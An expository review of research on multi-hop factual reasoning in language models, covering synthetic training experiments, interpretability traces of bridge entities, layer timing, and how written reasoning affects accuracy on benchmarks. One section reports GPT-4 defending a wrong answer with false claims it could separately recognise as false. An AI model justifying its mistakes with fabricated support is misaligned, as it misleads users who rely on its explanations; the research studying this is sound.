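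But the 76% may not reflect composition, because the sentence that leaves out Delia Crane's name states the two-hop fact in nearly the words of the test question. A model trained on "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" can answer a question about his friend's birthplace without identifying the friend. The researchers left these questions out of the later question training, but the model may already have seen the answers in sentences like this one.

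Other numbers in the paper also suggest recall. In the 76% version, a breakdown by attribute shows that the model named a person's friend or enemy correctly only 60% of the time. Every two-hop question goes through a friend or an enemy, so the model answered correctly more often than it could name the bridge entity. On questions where the model knew both single facts, its accuracy was 60%, lower than its overall accuracy. If it were combining facts, it should do better when it knows both. These results strongly suggest recall but don't prove it, because the paper's figures for single facts don't entirely agree with one another.

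The model almost never succeeded with the sentences that name the friend, although they too contain both Marcus Halloway and Ashford. It could probably predict Ashford from Delia Crane, the name just before it, without linking the city to Marcus. This matters for SOCRATES because it means two names can share a sentence many times without the model learning to go from one to the other. Llama did benefit when the invented couples' facts shared a document, so a shared text only sometimes creates a shortcut.

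The other reservation is that the models were small. The main one had 124 million parameters and the largest had 774 million, about a tenth of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Two-hop accuracy was 1% at all three sizes tested. Karmim and colleagues argue that size would not change their main result, because no number of parameters can supply what training left out, but they did not test this above 774 million parameters. They also point out that their artificial text cannot show whether related facts that happen to occur together in long real documents would have the same effect as explicit combinations.

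### What a fact needs before a model can combine it

Experiments in smaller artificial worlds show more precisely what kind of exposure matters. Zhang and colleagues' model failed when the second fact had never served as a second hop. But late in training, it began to answer questions whose first fact it had seen only alone, if the second fact had appeared in combinations.

The asymmetry could explain the puzzle about Llama. Among the 243 invented couples, the second fact was always something like Hay's birthplace, which the model had never had to look up from a description of Hay. In the successful experiment, only the first fact was new. The second was real, such as who created Scala, and the model may well have had to get to Scala from a description before, when training on ordinary text. If this explanation is right, the experiment should fail when a real first fact leads to an invented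 second one, but Balesni and colleagues did not test that order.

This would also explain why models do better on SOCRATES when the intermediate answer is a country rather than a year. In training, a model has presumably had to recall far more facts about countries identified only by description than about years identified that way. Nobody can check this directly for a commercial model without its training data.

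Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, show that a model can learn to combine facts it has never seen combined. In a world of 200 entities and 20 relations, their model learned all the individual facts but saw only 95% of them in two-hop examples. With normal training, it scored near zero on combinations of the remaining 5%. They then showed it each individual fact a second time, with a meaningless placeholder that moved the relation to where it would appear as the second step of a two-hop question. Accuracy on the held-out combinations eventually reached 100%.

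This method failed when only the held-out facts appeared in the new position, and worked only partly when some held-out facts were missing from that position. Without any two-hop examples, the model did not learn to combine even the facts that had appeared there. The model seems to need both examples of combining facts and a common format that links the held-out facts to the ones in those examples.

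This weakens Karmim and colleagues' conclusion. At least in this small world, a fact must have appeared as a second step, but a combination is only one way to give it that role. We don't know whether ordinary prose gives facts that role in other ways. The placeholder works because every question, unlike real sentences, has the same few symbols in the same order.

Changing the network can help too. A looped model passes its input through the same layers twice, so the second look-up can use the same stored facts as the first. Zhang and colleagues found that this let their model combine facts that had never served as second hops. But in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that neither their ordinary model nor their plain looped one ever exceeded 1.2% accuracy on questions whose bridge entity had not been a bridge in training. They attribute this to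 the design of each network. The ordinary model has different layers for each look-up, so it would need a second copy of every fact. The looped model can reuse its facts, but the bridge entity reaches the second pass mixed into the network's internal state, not in the form that a word in the text would have. They add that a looped model can succeed with many more two-hop sentences per fact than the two or four they used. Their models were poor at combining facts in general, with less than 32% accuracy even for familiar bridge entities, so the 1.2% is weak evidence that unfamiliar ones pose a particular problem.

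Their main experiment used looped models of their own design, which feed the bridge entity into the second pass in the same form as a word in the text. Two of the three designs answered almost all of the unfamiliar questions when the researchers trained them only on the final answer of each sentence. When they were trained on every word, as language models are, one of those two designs learned nothing about unfamiliar bridges. The other peaked at 78% on average and then got worse in most runs, finishing between 14% and 86%. It could still recall both facts but became worse at combining them.

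Many small-scale experiments, including the one that established this line of work in 2024, train the model only on the answer, so their successes may be harder to reproduce in a real language model than they seem.

### How the two mistakes distort a hop curve

Balesni and colleagues warn against two errors. A spurious success is a right answer that came from memory or a guess, which overstates the model's ability to combine facts. A spurious failure occurs when an artificial set-up prevents a model from doing something it can do elsewhere. If they had stopped after the invented couples, they could have wrongly reported that language models cannot combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps.

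Both errors affect a hop curve, which plots accuracy against the number of hops. Memorised pairings probably raise accuracy most at low hop counts, because many texts mention both a film and its director's year of birth, but few mention two things that are six links apart. When accuracy on real facts drops between two hops and four, part of the drop may come from the loss of these pairings, and the rest from the difficulty of combining more facts. Suppose a model truly combines facts for 40% of two-hop questions and 10% of four-hop ones, and has also memorised the answers to 30% of the two-hop questions it would otherwise miss. Its measured two-hop score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 58%. Measured accuracy then falls nearly sixfold, from 58% to 10%, when the true fall is fourfold.

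Guessing from the wording can make the curve look too flat. Its success depends mainly on the last relation in the chain, so it can raise accuracy about as much on long chains as on short ones. Changing the types of bridge entity from one length to the next can make the curve look either too steep or too flat.

When a test uses invented facts, accuracy can start so low that a further drop can't be measured. A model at chance on two hops will also be at chance on three, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy would fall if a question about real facts needed a third fact.

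The results for the first half of the invented people show that an accuracy curve can mislead even in a carefully controlled experiment. In the best version, the model answered 99% of one-hop questions, 76% of two-hop questions and 1% of three-hop questions. The extra text stated two-hop facts but never three-hop ones. If the model was reciting what it had read, accuracy dropped after two hops because the text contained no three-hop facts, and the drop doesn't show how far the model can reason.

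Questions like Greenblatt's largely avoid both problems, because they use real facts, and most of the pairings are too odd for anyone to have written down. They are better evidence than the Wikidata chains of how often recent models correctly combine two remembered facts. However, the unstated step in most of them is a number, and on SOCRATES, models did far worse when that step was a year than when it was a country. A model that gets 60% of these questions right may do considerably better when the unstated step is a place.

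## What happens inside the model between the first fact and the second

Researchers have found the bridge entity inside a model most clearly in questions whose unstated step is a place. The best-known example is "the capital of the state containing Dallas", which requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku processes this question and answers "Austin" without writing "Texas" first.

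### Tracing Texas

A language model is a stack of layers. For each word of the prompt (strictly, each token), the model holds a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which every layer updates. Part of each layer, called attention, copies information from earlier words to later ones. The rest of the layer processes each word separately and supplies much of the model's stored knowledge.

Hidden states are hard to read directly, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the first using 30 million "features". Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers then traced which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. For the Dallas question, they found these steps:

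1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city.
3. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together favour "Austin".
4. The Dallas features also favour "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

The direct path, a subject–object shortcut, operates alongside the two-step path in the same answer, so a model sometimes both combines the two facts and uses the shortcut.

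This trace describes the imitation network, so the researchers tested it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model produced words that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The answer must therefore depend heavily on the Texas step, because changing that step was enough to override whatever the direct path contributed.

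This is one successful case, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But other researchers have found the same step in other models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found small groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that link a city to its state, and changed the model's output by adjusting them. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested Google's small Gemma 2 2B model on 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the bridge entity and half with a country. Their automated method found features for the bridge entity in 97 of the questions, and a manual check found them in two more.

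Patel and colleagues also found that suppressing the bridge features made the right answer less probable, while doubling their strength made it more probable. Both effects held even for questions that Gemma had answered incorrectly. So a model can fail a two-hop question even when it represents the bridge entity, if that representation is too weak to determine the answer.

Capitals are probably a favourable case, since people often write about them. Khandelwal and Pavlick found no sign of the director when Llama was given a film and gave its director's year of birth. The two results could differ because of the questions or how the researchers searched.

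### Running out of layers

When a model answers immediately, the question passes through its layers once, from bottom to top. The second look-up needs the bridge entity, so it can only happen in layers above the one where that entity forms. If the entity forms late, or the upper layers do not hold the second fact, the model can fail even though it stores both facts.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed this explanation in *Hopping Too Late* after studying six models on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". They copied a hidden state from the question into another prompt that led the model to describe what the state represented. If the model described John Lennon, the bridge between the two facts, they counted the bridge as present at that layer. The bridge appeared at the word "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, usually in the early layers. The answer,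 Yoko Ono, appeared later, at the end of the question.

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 12 when it failed. That fits the idea that failures happen when the model completes the first hop late. But the pattern held in only four of the six models, and in two of those four the difference was about one layer or less. In the two models where it did not hold, the bridge appeared slightly earlier on failed questions.

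In one experiment, they took a hidden state from a later layer and put it back at an earlier one, so that it would run through the lower layers again. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures on questions whose facts the model had learned. However, they counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs. Some corrections may be due to chance, so these percentages are best read as upper limits on how many failures the extra pass can fix.

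Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the timing directly by inserting a hidden state for the correct bridge entity at different layers of two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Without this insertion, the models got 3% to 6% of the second hops right. Inserting it in the early-to-middle layers raised this to 20% to 26%, not far below the 22% to 34% they scored when the prompt named the entity. Inserting it in the late layers did not work.

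The bridge has to be in a form that the second look-up can use, as well as be available in time. Shi fine-tuned models on changed facts, such as a new country of citizenship for a person. The models could repeat the new fact at least 97% of the time, but they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that used it as a first hop, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. They often named the country instead. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden state at the bridge was still usually closer to the old country than to the new one.

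When Shi replaced that hidden state with the one the model produces when it processes the new country's name, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version rose from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model and the training method. In models without fine-tuning, the same replacement gave 57–68%, compared with 43–51% on the original chains without it. Yet these models gave 86–91% of the second facts correctly. Differences between the tests may explain some of the remaining shortfall, but models probably also fail at the second look-up itself.

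### Upper layers that never learned the fact

Zhang and colleagues give a reason why the second look-up fails in their artificial world, which has 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. Their eight-layer network saw every fact on its own. It also saw two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts, but the other 5% never appeared in one. The researchers then tested new two-hop questions of four kinds, first on this ordinary network and then on a looped one, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four:

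| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in two-hop questions | Seen in two-hop questions | 100% | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Seen in two-hop questions | Partial success, late in training | 97% |
| Seen in two-hop questions | Seen only alone | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance | 84% |

In the ordinary network, the bridge entity had formed by layer 5, and the second look-up took place in the layers above. When a question needs a single fact, the lower layers have found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple linear formula reproduces almost everything the upper layers do in this case. In a two-hop question, the same layers receive the bridge entity and have to look up a fact about it. If that fact appeared in training only on its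 own, never as a second hop, these layers were not trained to look it up.

To test the explanation, the researchers trained the upper layers a little more on the single facts that had appeared only alone, supplying them as hidden states instead of words. Accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question the model had failed, although the extra training included no two-hop questions. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) describes a complementary test that removed chosen facts from the second hop in training. The model then failed on questions that needed those facts as the second hop, even though it had seen them in other roles.

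This is why an ordinary network needs a second copy of a fact in its later layers before it can use that fact as a second hop. Large models presumably have this second copy for only some facts, which would explain why the composition rate varies so much between questions with the same number of hops.

A looped network can use one copy for both look-ups. Zhang and colleagues also tested looped networks on facts from Wikidata written as ordinary sentences. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, these networks scored between 62% and 79%, lower than the GPT-style network in the table but far above chance.

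Looping works less well when training includes fewer two-hop questions. Zhang and colleagues used about seven for each fact that appeared in them. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports accuracy "far from perfect" with two per fact, and the plain looped network that failed in Zhang and Chen's tests was also trained on few.

In a further experiment, Zhang and Chen changed their best design to pass on the bridge entity as a raw hidden state instead of an input word. With training only on answers, its final accuracy on unfamiliar bridges fell from 99% to 2%. The first pass still identified the correct bridge at least 99.9% of the time, so the second pass failed because of the form in which it received the entity. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) attributes failures in small networks to the same mismatch between how an entity is represented as output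 and as input. Its remedy is to add trivial training examples that map each bridge entity to itself.

Redesigning a network in these ways is easier than controlling an existing one. For instance, Balesni and colleagues tried training specific facts into specific layers of Llama, but this did not work.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

The account so far has the first hop finishing before the second begins. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, checked whether this holds for longer chains. They used the same copying method as Biran and colleagues on questions of two to four hops that the models answered correctly, and recorded the first layer at which each entity could be read. They looked for the bridge entities at the subject of the question and for the answer at its last word. The averages were:

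| Hops | Llama 3 8B: first bridge | Llama 3 8B: answer | GPT-J 6B: first bridge | GPT-J 6B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

At two hops, the bridge entity appears before the answer in both models, as expected. At three hops, the answer appears in Llama after the first bridge entity but before the second, which appears at layer 7.4 on average. At four hops, Llama's answer appears before the first bridge entity. The averages for GPT-J, an older open model, do not show this reversal, though it answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly.

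Liu and colleagues conclude that models do not work through long chains one hop at a time. They propose that the early layers retrieve many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects the relevant ones.

But an answer that appears early may be only a relation–object shortcut, a guess from the question's wording. The questions in this study may have allowed many such guesses. By the paper's counts, Llama 3 8B answered 41% of the four-hop questions whose individual facts it knew. Much larger models scored at most 12% on Detkov and colleagues' four-hop chains, which excluded some shortcuts.

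The researchers also tested whether the early signal affects the answer by disrupting hidden states at different words. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the end of the question did more damage than disrupting them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama, disrupting the end of the question did much less damage than disrupting the subject. The early signal therefore seems to influence the answer considerably in GPT-J, the weaker model, but only a little in Llama.

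The study undermines the assumption that longer chains follow the same orderly sequence as the two-hop Dallas chain. It also shows that the layer at which an entity becomes readable is weak evidence of how the model reached it. It does not overturn the Dallas result itself, because that chain has only two hops and the evidence for its Texas step comes from interventions that changed the model's answer, which does not depend on when "Austin" first becomes readable.

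A model can still work through a chain of steps in order when the chain leaves less room for guessing, at least in the case of DeepSeek V3. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined how that model solved a system of equations. The intermediate values formed at successively deeper layers when the model answered immediately, but when it wrote out its reasoning, each value formed just before the model wrote it.

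### Moving hidden states out of written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning produces a hidden state at every word, and some of these states can lead it to the answer without the surrounding text. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write out their reasoning on 25 sets of questions and saved the hidden states. They then asked each question again, told the model to give only the answer, and replaced the prompt's last hidden state with a saved one.

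On average, 17% of the saved states led Llama to the correct answer, and 28% did so for Qwen. With no replacement, Llama answered 46% of the questions correctly and Qwen 52%. A state picked at random from the reasoning is therefore more likely to make a direct answer worse than to improve it.

The successful states were still useful when averaged. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas used the average successful state and the average failed one to find a direction that favoured the right answer, then turned the prompt's last hidden state to point that way. Accuracy rose to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, above the 69% and 77% they reached with written reasoning.

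This does not give models a way to answer without reasoning. The researchers needed the correct answer to decide which states had succeeded, so each direction contains information the model would not have had. Using an average direction for a whole set of questions did not help, and neither did trying to predict the direction from the question alone. On arithmetic, the models still wrote short calculations. Few of the tasks resemble chains of recalled facts.

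The more modest finding is that a model can pass through a useful state and still write the wrong answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), an earlier study of the same two models on school mathematics problems, found at least one successful replacement for almost every problem, even when the written reasoning was wrong. When the researchers replaced the successful states with random numbers, 20.7% of the replacements still worked, so luck accounts for some of the successes but probably not most.

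### Why writing the bridge down should help

Once the model has written "Texas", the word becomes part of its input, so the second look-up can start from the first layer, as it would if a user had asked for the capital of Texas. The model can then use the same copy of the fact that it uses for direct questions, even if its upper layers never learned a second copy.

If this explanation is right, writing out the steps should help most when a model knows the second fact but has rarely used it as a second hop. That fits the earlier results for the invented couples and for the year questions in SOCRATES.

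Filler tokens should help less than writing out the bridge entity, because they do not feed that entity back into the first layer as a word. This fits Greenblatt's four-hop results, which stayed at or near chance even with filler.

When a model writes down each intermediate answer, its accuracy over several steps should be close to the product of its accuracies on the single facts. For Claude Opus 4.5 on Greenblatt's chains, that product is about 99%, and the model's score with written reasoning was within three points of it.

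Writing out an intermediate step cannot supply a fact that the model lacks, and it makes a wrong result as easy to use in the next step as a correct one. If the model writes "Oklahoma" where it should have written "Texas", the second look-up will still work, but it will return Oklahoma City as the capital instead of Austin.

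## Four-hop questions with written reasoning

Each of the 967 test questions in *Omanic* comes with four sub-questions and their answers, so researchers can check whether a model's accuracy with written reasoning is close to the product of its accuracies on the separate steps. Gu and colleagues generated the questions with a language model, and ten trained students then spent about 300 hours checking and correcting them.

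One question concerns the home country of the author of the play *Candida*. It asks which of that country's political parties began as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose a committee of 3 from 7 candidates. It breaks down like this:

| Step | Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who wrote *Candida*? | Bernard Shaw |
| 2 | What was Shaw's country of citizenship? | Ireland |
| 3 | How many committees of 3 can 7 candidates form? | 35 |
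| 4 | Which Irish party began 35 years before 1968? | Fine Gael |

The model chooses between Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin. All four are Irish parties, so it could work out the country from the options without knowing who wrote *Candida*. Step 3 is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the steps before it, so the longest run of dependent steps is three. Every Omanic question includes at least one mathematical step, so the test measures both recall and calculation.

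### What the scores mean with four options

Gu and colleagues asked each model for the answer alone, and then asked it to think step by step first:

| Model | Answer only | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 67% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 77% |

The 77% is the highest score with written reasoning in the study, which did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

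The first column does not always measure latent reasoning. When told to give only the answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still wrote 611 tokens on average, so it was probably often reasoning in writing. GPT-5.4 averaged only 13, so its two scores are the better comparison.

With four options, a model that knows nothing will score about 25%. If a model solves a share s of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is s + 0.25 × (1 − s). GPT-5.4 scored 49% without written reasoning and 71% with it, so by this formula it solved about 32% and 61% of the questions. Written reasoning therefore nearly doubled the share it solved, while its score rose by less than half.

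Without options to choose from, the scores were much lower. GPT-5.4's answer matched the reference answer exactly 23% of the time without written reasoning and 27% with it. These figures are too low because exact matching marks a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently, but the options clearly help.

### Multiplying the steps

Gu and colleagues also tested each step separately, giving the model the correct answers to the earlier steps. With written reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 93.8%, 95.7%, 92.7% and 79.6% on the four steps. The product of these scores is 66%, almost 5 points below the 70.8% it scored on the full questions.

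Guessing explains part of the difference, but it affects the calculation twice. The separate steps also had four options, so some of the correct answers to them were guesses. A lucky guess on a separate step doesn't help with the full question, where the intermediate steps have no options. On the other hand, a model that loses its way in the full question can still guess the final answer. Correcting for both gives:

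| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 93.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 79.6% | 66% |
| Without lucky guesses | 91.7% | 94.2% | 90.2% | 72.8% | 57% |

If GPT-5.4 can do all four steps for 57% of the questions and guesses on the other 43%, it should score 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.25 = 68%. Its actual score was about 3 points higher, but with 967 questions, chance could explain most of that difference. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 without written reasoning predicts 47%, and it scored 49%.

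A second comparison suggests that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 combines facts less reliably than its overall accuracy implies. Gu and colleagues grouped the questions by how many of the four steps a model got wrong when asked them separately. When models got every step right, they still answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly without written reasoning, averaged across models. If GPT-5.4 is typical, it must make up for these failures by answering other questions correctly despite missing a step, perhaps by ruling out some of the options. An accuracy close to the product can therefore result from two large errors that cancel out.

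### When facts are missing

On questions where models got every separate step right, written reasoning raised accuracy by 21.9 points, to about 82%. Some of the remaining 18% reflects missing knowledge rather than failure to combine facts, because models guess some steps correctly. Judging by GPT-5.4's corrected figures, about 14% of these questions include at least one lucky guess. At that rate, a model that combined facts perfectly would score about 89% on this group.

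The benefit of written reasoning shrank with each additional step that models got wrong, and it disappeared when they got three wrong (−0.7 points). Gu and colleagues call this a "knowledge floor". In the *Candida* example, a model can use written reasoning to reach Ireland and 1933, but it still has to know which party was founded that year. Questions with three unknown steps probably concern obscure subjects, so models may be guessing among the options with or without written reasoning.

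### Are later hops harder?

Step 4 was the hardest step for every model whose step scores Gu and colleagues list. When models had to use their own earlier answers, without written reasoning, they got step 4 wrong 33.0% of the time on average. When they were given the correct earlier answers, the error rate was 4.7 percentage points lower. Error propagation, where one wrong answer spoils the next step, therefore accounts for about a seventh of the errors at step 4.

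GPT-5.4 did about equally well on the first three steps, but its accuracy dropped 13 points on the fourth. Gu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is inherently more fragile in later steps. Their data don't establish this, because the fourth step also differs from the others in content, and if position were the cause, accuracy should decline gradually. Even on its own, with the earlier answers filled in, a fourth step like "Which Irish party began 35 years before 1968?" is hard because it requires a subtraction and the founding dates of several parties.

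The way the questions were chosen may also have made the last step harder. The generation procedure discards any question that at least two of four small models answer correctly. The full question has the same answer options as its last step, so an easy last step makes a question easier to guess and more likely to be discarded.

A fairer test keeps every step equally difficult. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a list that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the model received one word and added its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

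The later turns were harder even though the task had not changed. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so for large models a step is not harder merely because it comes late. But the more of their own errors the history contained, the more new ones they made, possibly because they have learned to continue text in the style in which it began. This error propagation differs from the kind in Omanic because earlier mistakes make new ones more likely instead of passing on a wrong value.

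Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why.

Longer problems can also be harder because they contain more things to confuse. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave small open models seven kinds of problem in logic, arithmetic and code, and lengthened the problems without changing the skill required. Accuracy dropped sharply, mostly because of one or two kinds of error in each task, while most other kinds hardly increased. In a problem with 50 actions to keep track of, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name.

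At these points, the networks usually contained signals for both the right answer and the wrong one. Switching off one of a network's attention units often restored the right answer. The study used "hop" for any step of reasoning, so its error rates do not apply to chains of facts. But it suggests that a long chain may fail mainly at one kind of step, such as choosing between similar names, rather than each step adding a little to the risk of error.

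### Mistakes that models defend

Models sometimes generate false statements that support an earlier mistake. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) describe how GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. When they asked GPT-4 separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no.

They tested this with 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. GPT-4 and the original ChatGPT nearly always began with "yes" or "no", so they committed to an answer before reasoning. GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly. But when asked separately about the false claims they had made to support their answers, GPT-4 recognised 87% as false and ChatGPT 67%. These recognition rates may be somewhat inflated, because the correct reply to the checking question was always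 "no".

Asking the models to think step by step eliminated most errors, including all those on the senator questions. When GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning nearly always contained a false claim that it could identify as false when the claim was presented separately. Writing the reasoning first prevents the model from answering too early, but it can still make a mistake partway through and build on it.

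A newer study, *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in two small Qwen3 models. The researchers used a larger model to find the false step in each failed chain of reasoning and turn it into a separate question. In nearly 70% of the cases with a false step, the small models answered that question correctly. The researchers conclude that the surrounding reasoning misled them.

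That figure probably overstates the effect of context, because a model will often get a step it first got wrong right on a second attempt anyway. If a model recalls a fact correctly 70% of the time, it will get 70% of its failures right when asked again, even if context makes no difference.

### Can a model recover?

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* that models that reason at length often miss mistakes when they stop to check their work. The researchers put false statements into 863 questions about the technical documents that define how the internet works. The model consistently gave false answers to 484 of these questions and consistently rejected the false statements in only 92.

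Even in the chains that led to false answers, the model corrected or rejected about three-quarters of the planted errors. But it then made up further facts that fitted the question, about five per chain. When the question contained no false statements, the chains that led to false answers had about twice as many moments of reflection as those that led to correct ones. Reflection may not have caused the errors, since harder questions may lead to more of both.

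The researchers also corrected mistakes in false chains and let the model continue. It accepted 72% of the corrections but reversed the false answer in only 22.5% of the cases. Earlier corrections had more effect than later ones.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, obtained much more encouraging results. They took correct reasoning from nine open models and inserted a wrong step, an invented fact or irrelevant text. They then had each model continue eight times from that point. In most conditions, the models reached the right answer in a majority of attempts on nearly every problem. Small models recovered less often, and early disruptions did more damage than late ones.

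Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" seemed to help. Paraphrasing the reasoning in a way that removed these expressions of doubt lowered accuracy, even though the content was still correct. However, recovering from some disruptions more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

The two studies' results probably differ because of what the models knew. von Recum and colleagues used only problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine models had already solved, so a model could find a planted error by redoing the work. Many of the questions about internet documents concerned facts the model had not learned. A wrong fact is also harder to check than a wrong calculation. A model can redo a calculation, but if it has wrongly named Oscar Wilde as the author of *Candida*, it can only try to remember again unless it looks the play up.

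### Written reasoning also helps with single facts

Written reasoning may help by giving the model another chance to remember a fact. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Ma and Hewitt found that written reasoning raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions from 45% to 60%, even though these questions need only one fact and there is nothing to combine. Training the model on trivia, with a reward for correct answers, raised its accuracy to 70%.

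Some of the trivia may need more than one fact. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) therefore used question sets that were mostly or entirely single-hop, and tested models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. Reasoning still helped, and it helped no more on complex questions than on simple ones, although there were too few complex questions to rule out a difference.

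They found two causes. One is that the extra tokens give the model room for more computation, which is also why filler tokens help. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning.

Reasoning also helps because recalling related facts makes the right one easier to find. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, Gemini gave a wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. It also succeeded with reasoning off when the researchers gave it the list without the tenth king, but not when they gave it meaningless text of similar length.

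These related facts can be wrong. On one set of questions, Gemini's final answer was correct 71% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were true, and 32% of the time when at least one was false. Much of that gap arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. The gap was much smaller, but still present, when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The remaining gap is still only an association, as Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 sources. An experimenter would have to insert false facts into the reasoning to show that they cause wrong answers.

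Models also seem to store many facts that they can't produce when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage before it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it.

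The test for knowing a fact is much stricter than the test for storing it, which widens the gap. But in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the unknown facts they had stored and at most 20% of those they had not. The models seem to be finding facts they already have, because storage should matter less if they were mainly working out the answers from other facts.

Recalled and inferred claims are hard to tell apart because a model may write several sentences of reasoning and still be recalling a single fact. A model can also fail to recall a fact when it answers immediately but recall it when it reasons in writing first. The composition rate therefore depends on how the experimenter tested the single facts.

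The same problem affects the gains on Omanic. Written reasoning improved GPT-5.4's accuracy on every separate step, from 86% to 94% on the first and from 66% to 80% on the fourth. With the correction for guessing, those improvements alone predict a rise from 47% to 68% on the full questions, close to the actual rise from 49% to 71%. Better recall and arithmetic at each step could therefore explain most of GPT-5.4's gain. But models also gained 22 points on questions where they had answered every step correctly, which suggests that written reasoning also helps them combine facts.

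## Rare entities and common ones

A language model's accuracy on a single fact depends heavily on how well known the subject is. A model can therefore be more likely to get a one-hop question about an obscure person wrong than a two-hop question about famous people.

Two 2023 studies found that language models know more about common entities than rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues estimated how often the entities in two large sets of questions appeared in training text. Mallen and colleagues used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities ranging from famous to obscure. According to *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025), results on PopQA also showed that larger models memorise more facts about popular entities but still need to look up facts about rare ones.

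Researchers usually can't search a company's training text, so most measure an entity's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They call common entities the "head", rare ones the "tail", and those in between the "torso".

### Long answers about rivers, disasters and cars

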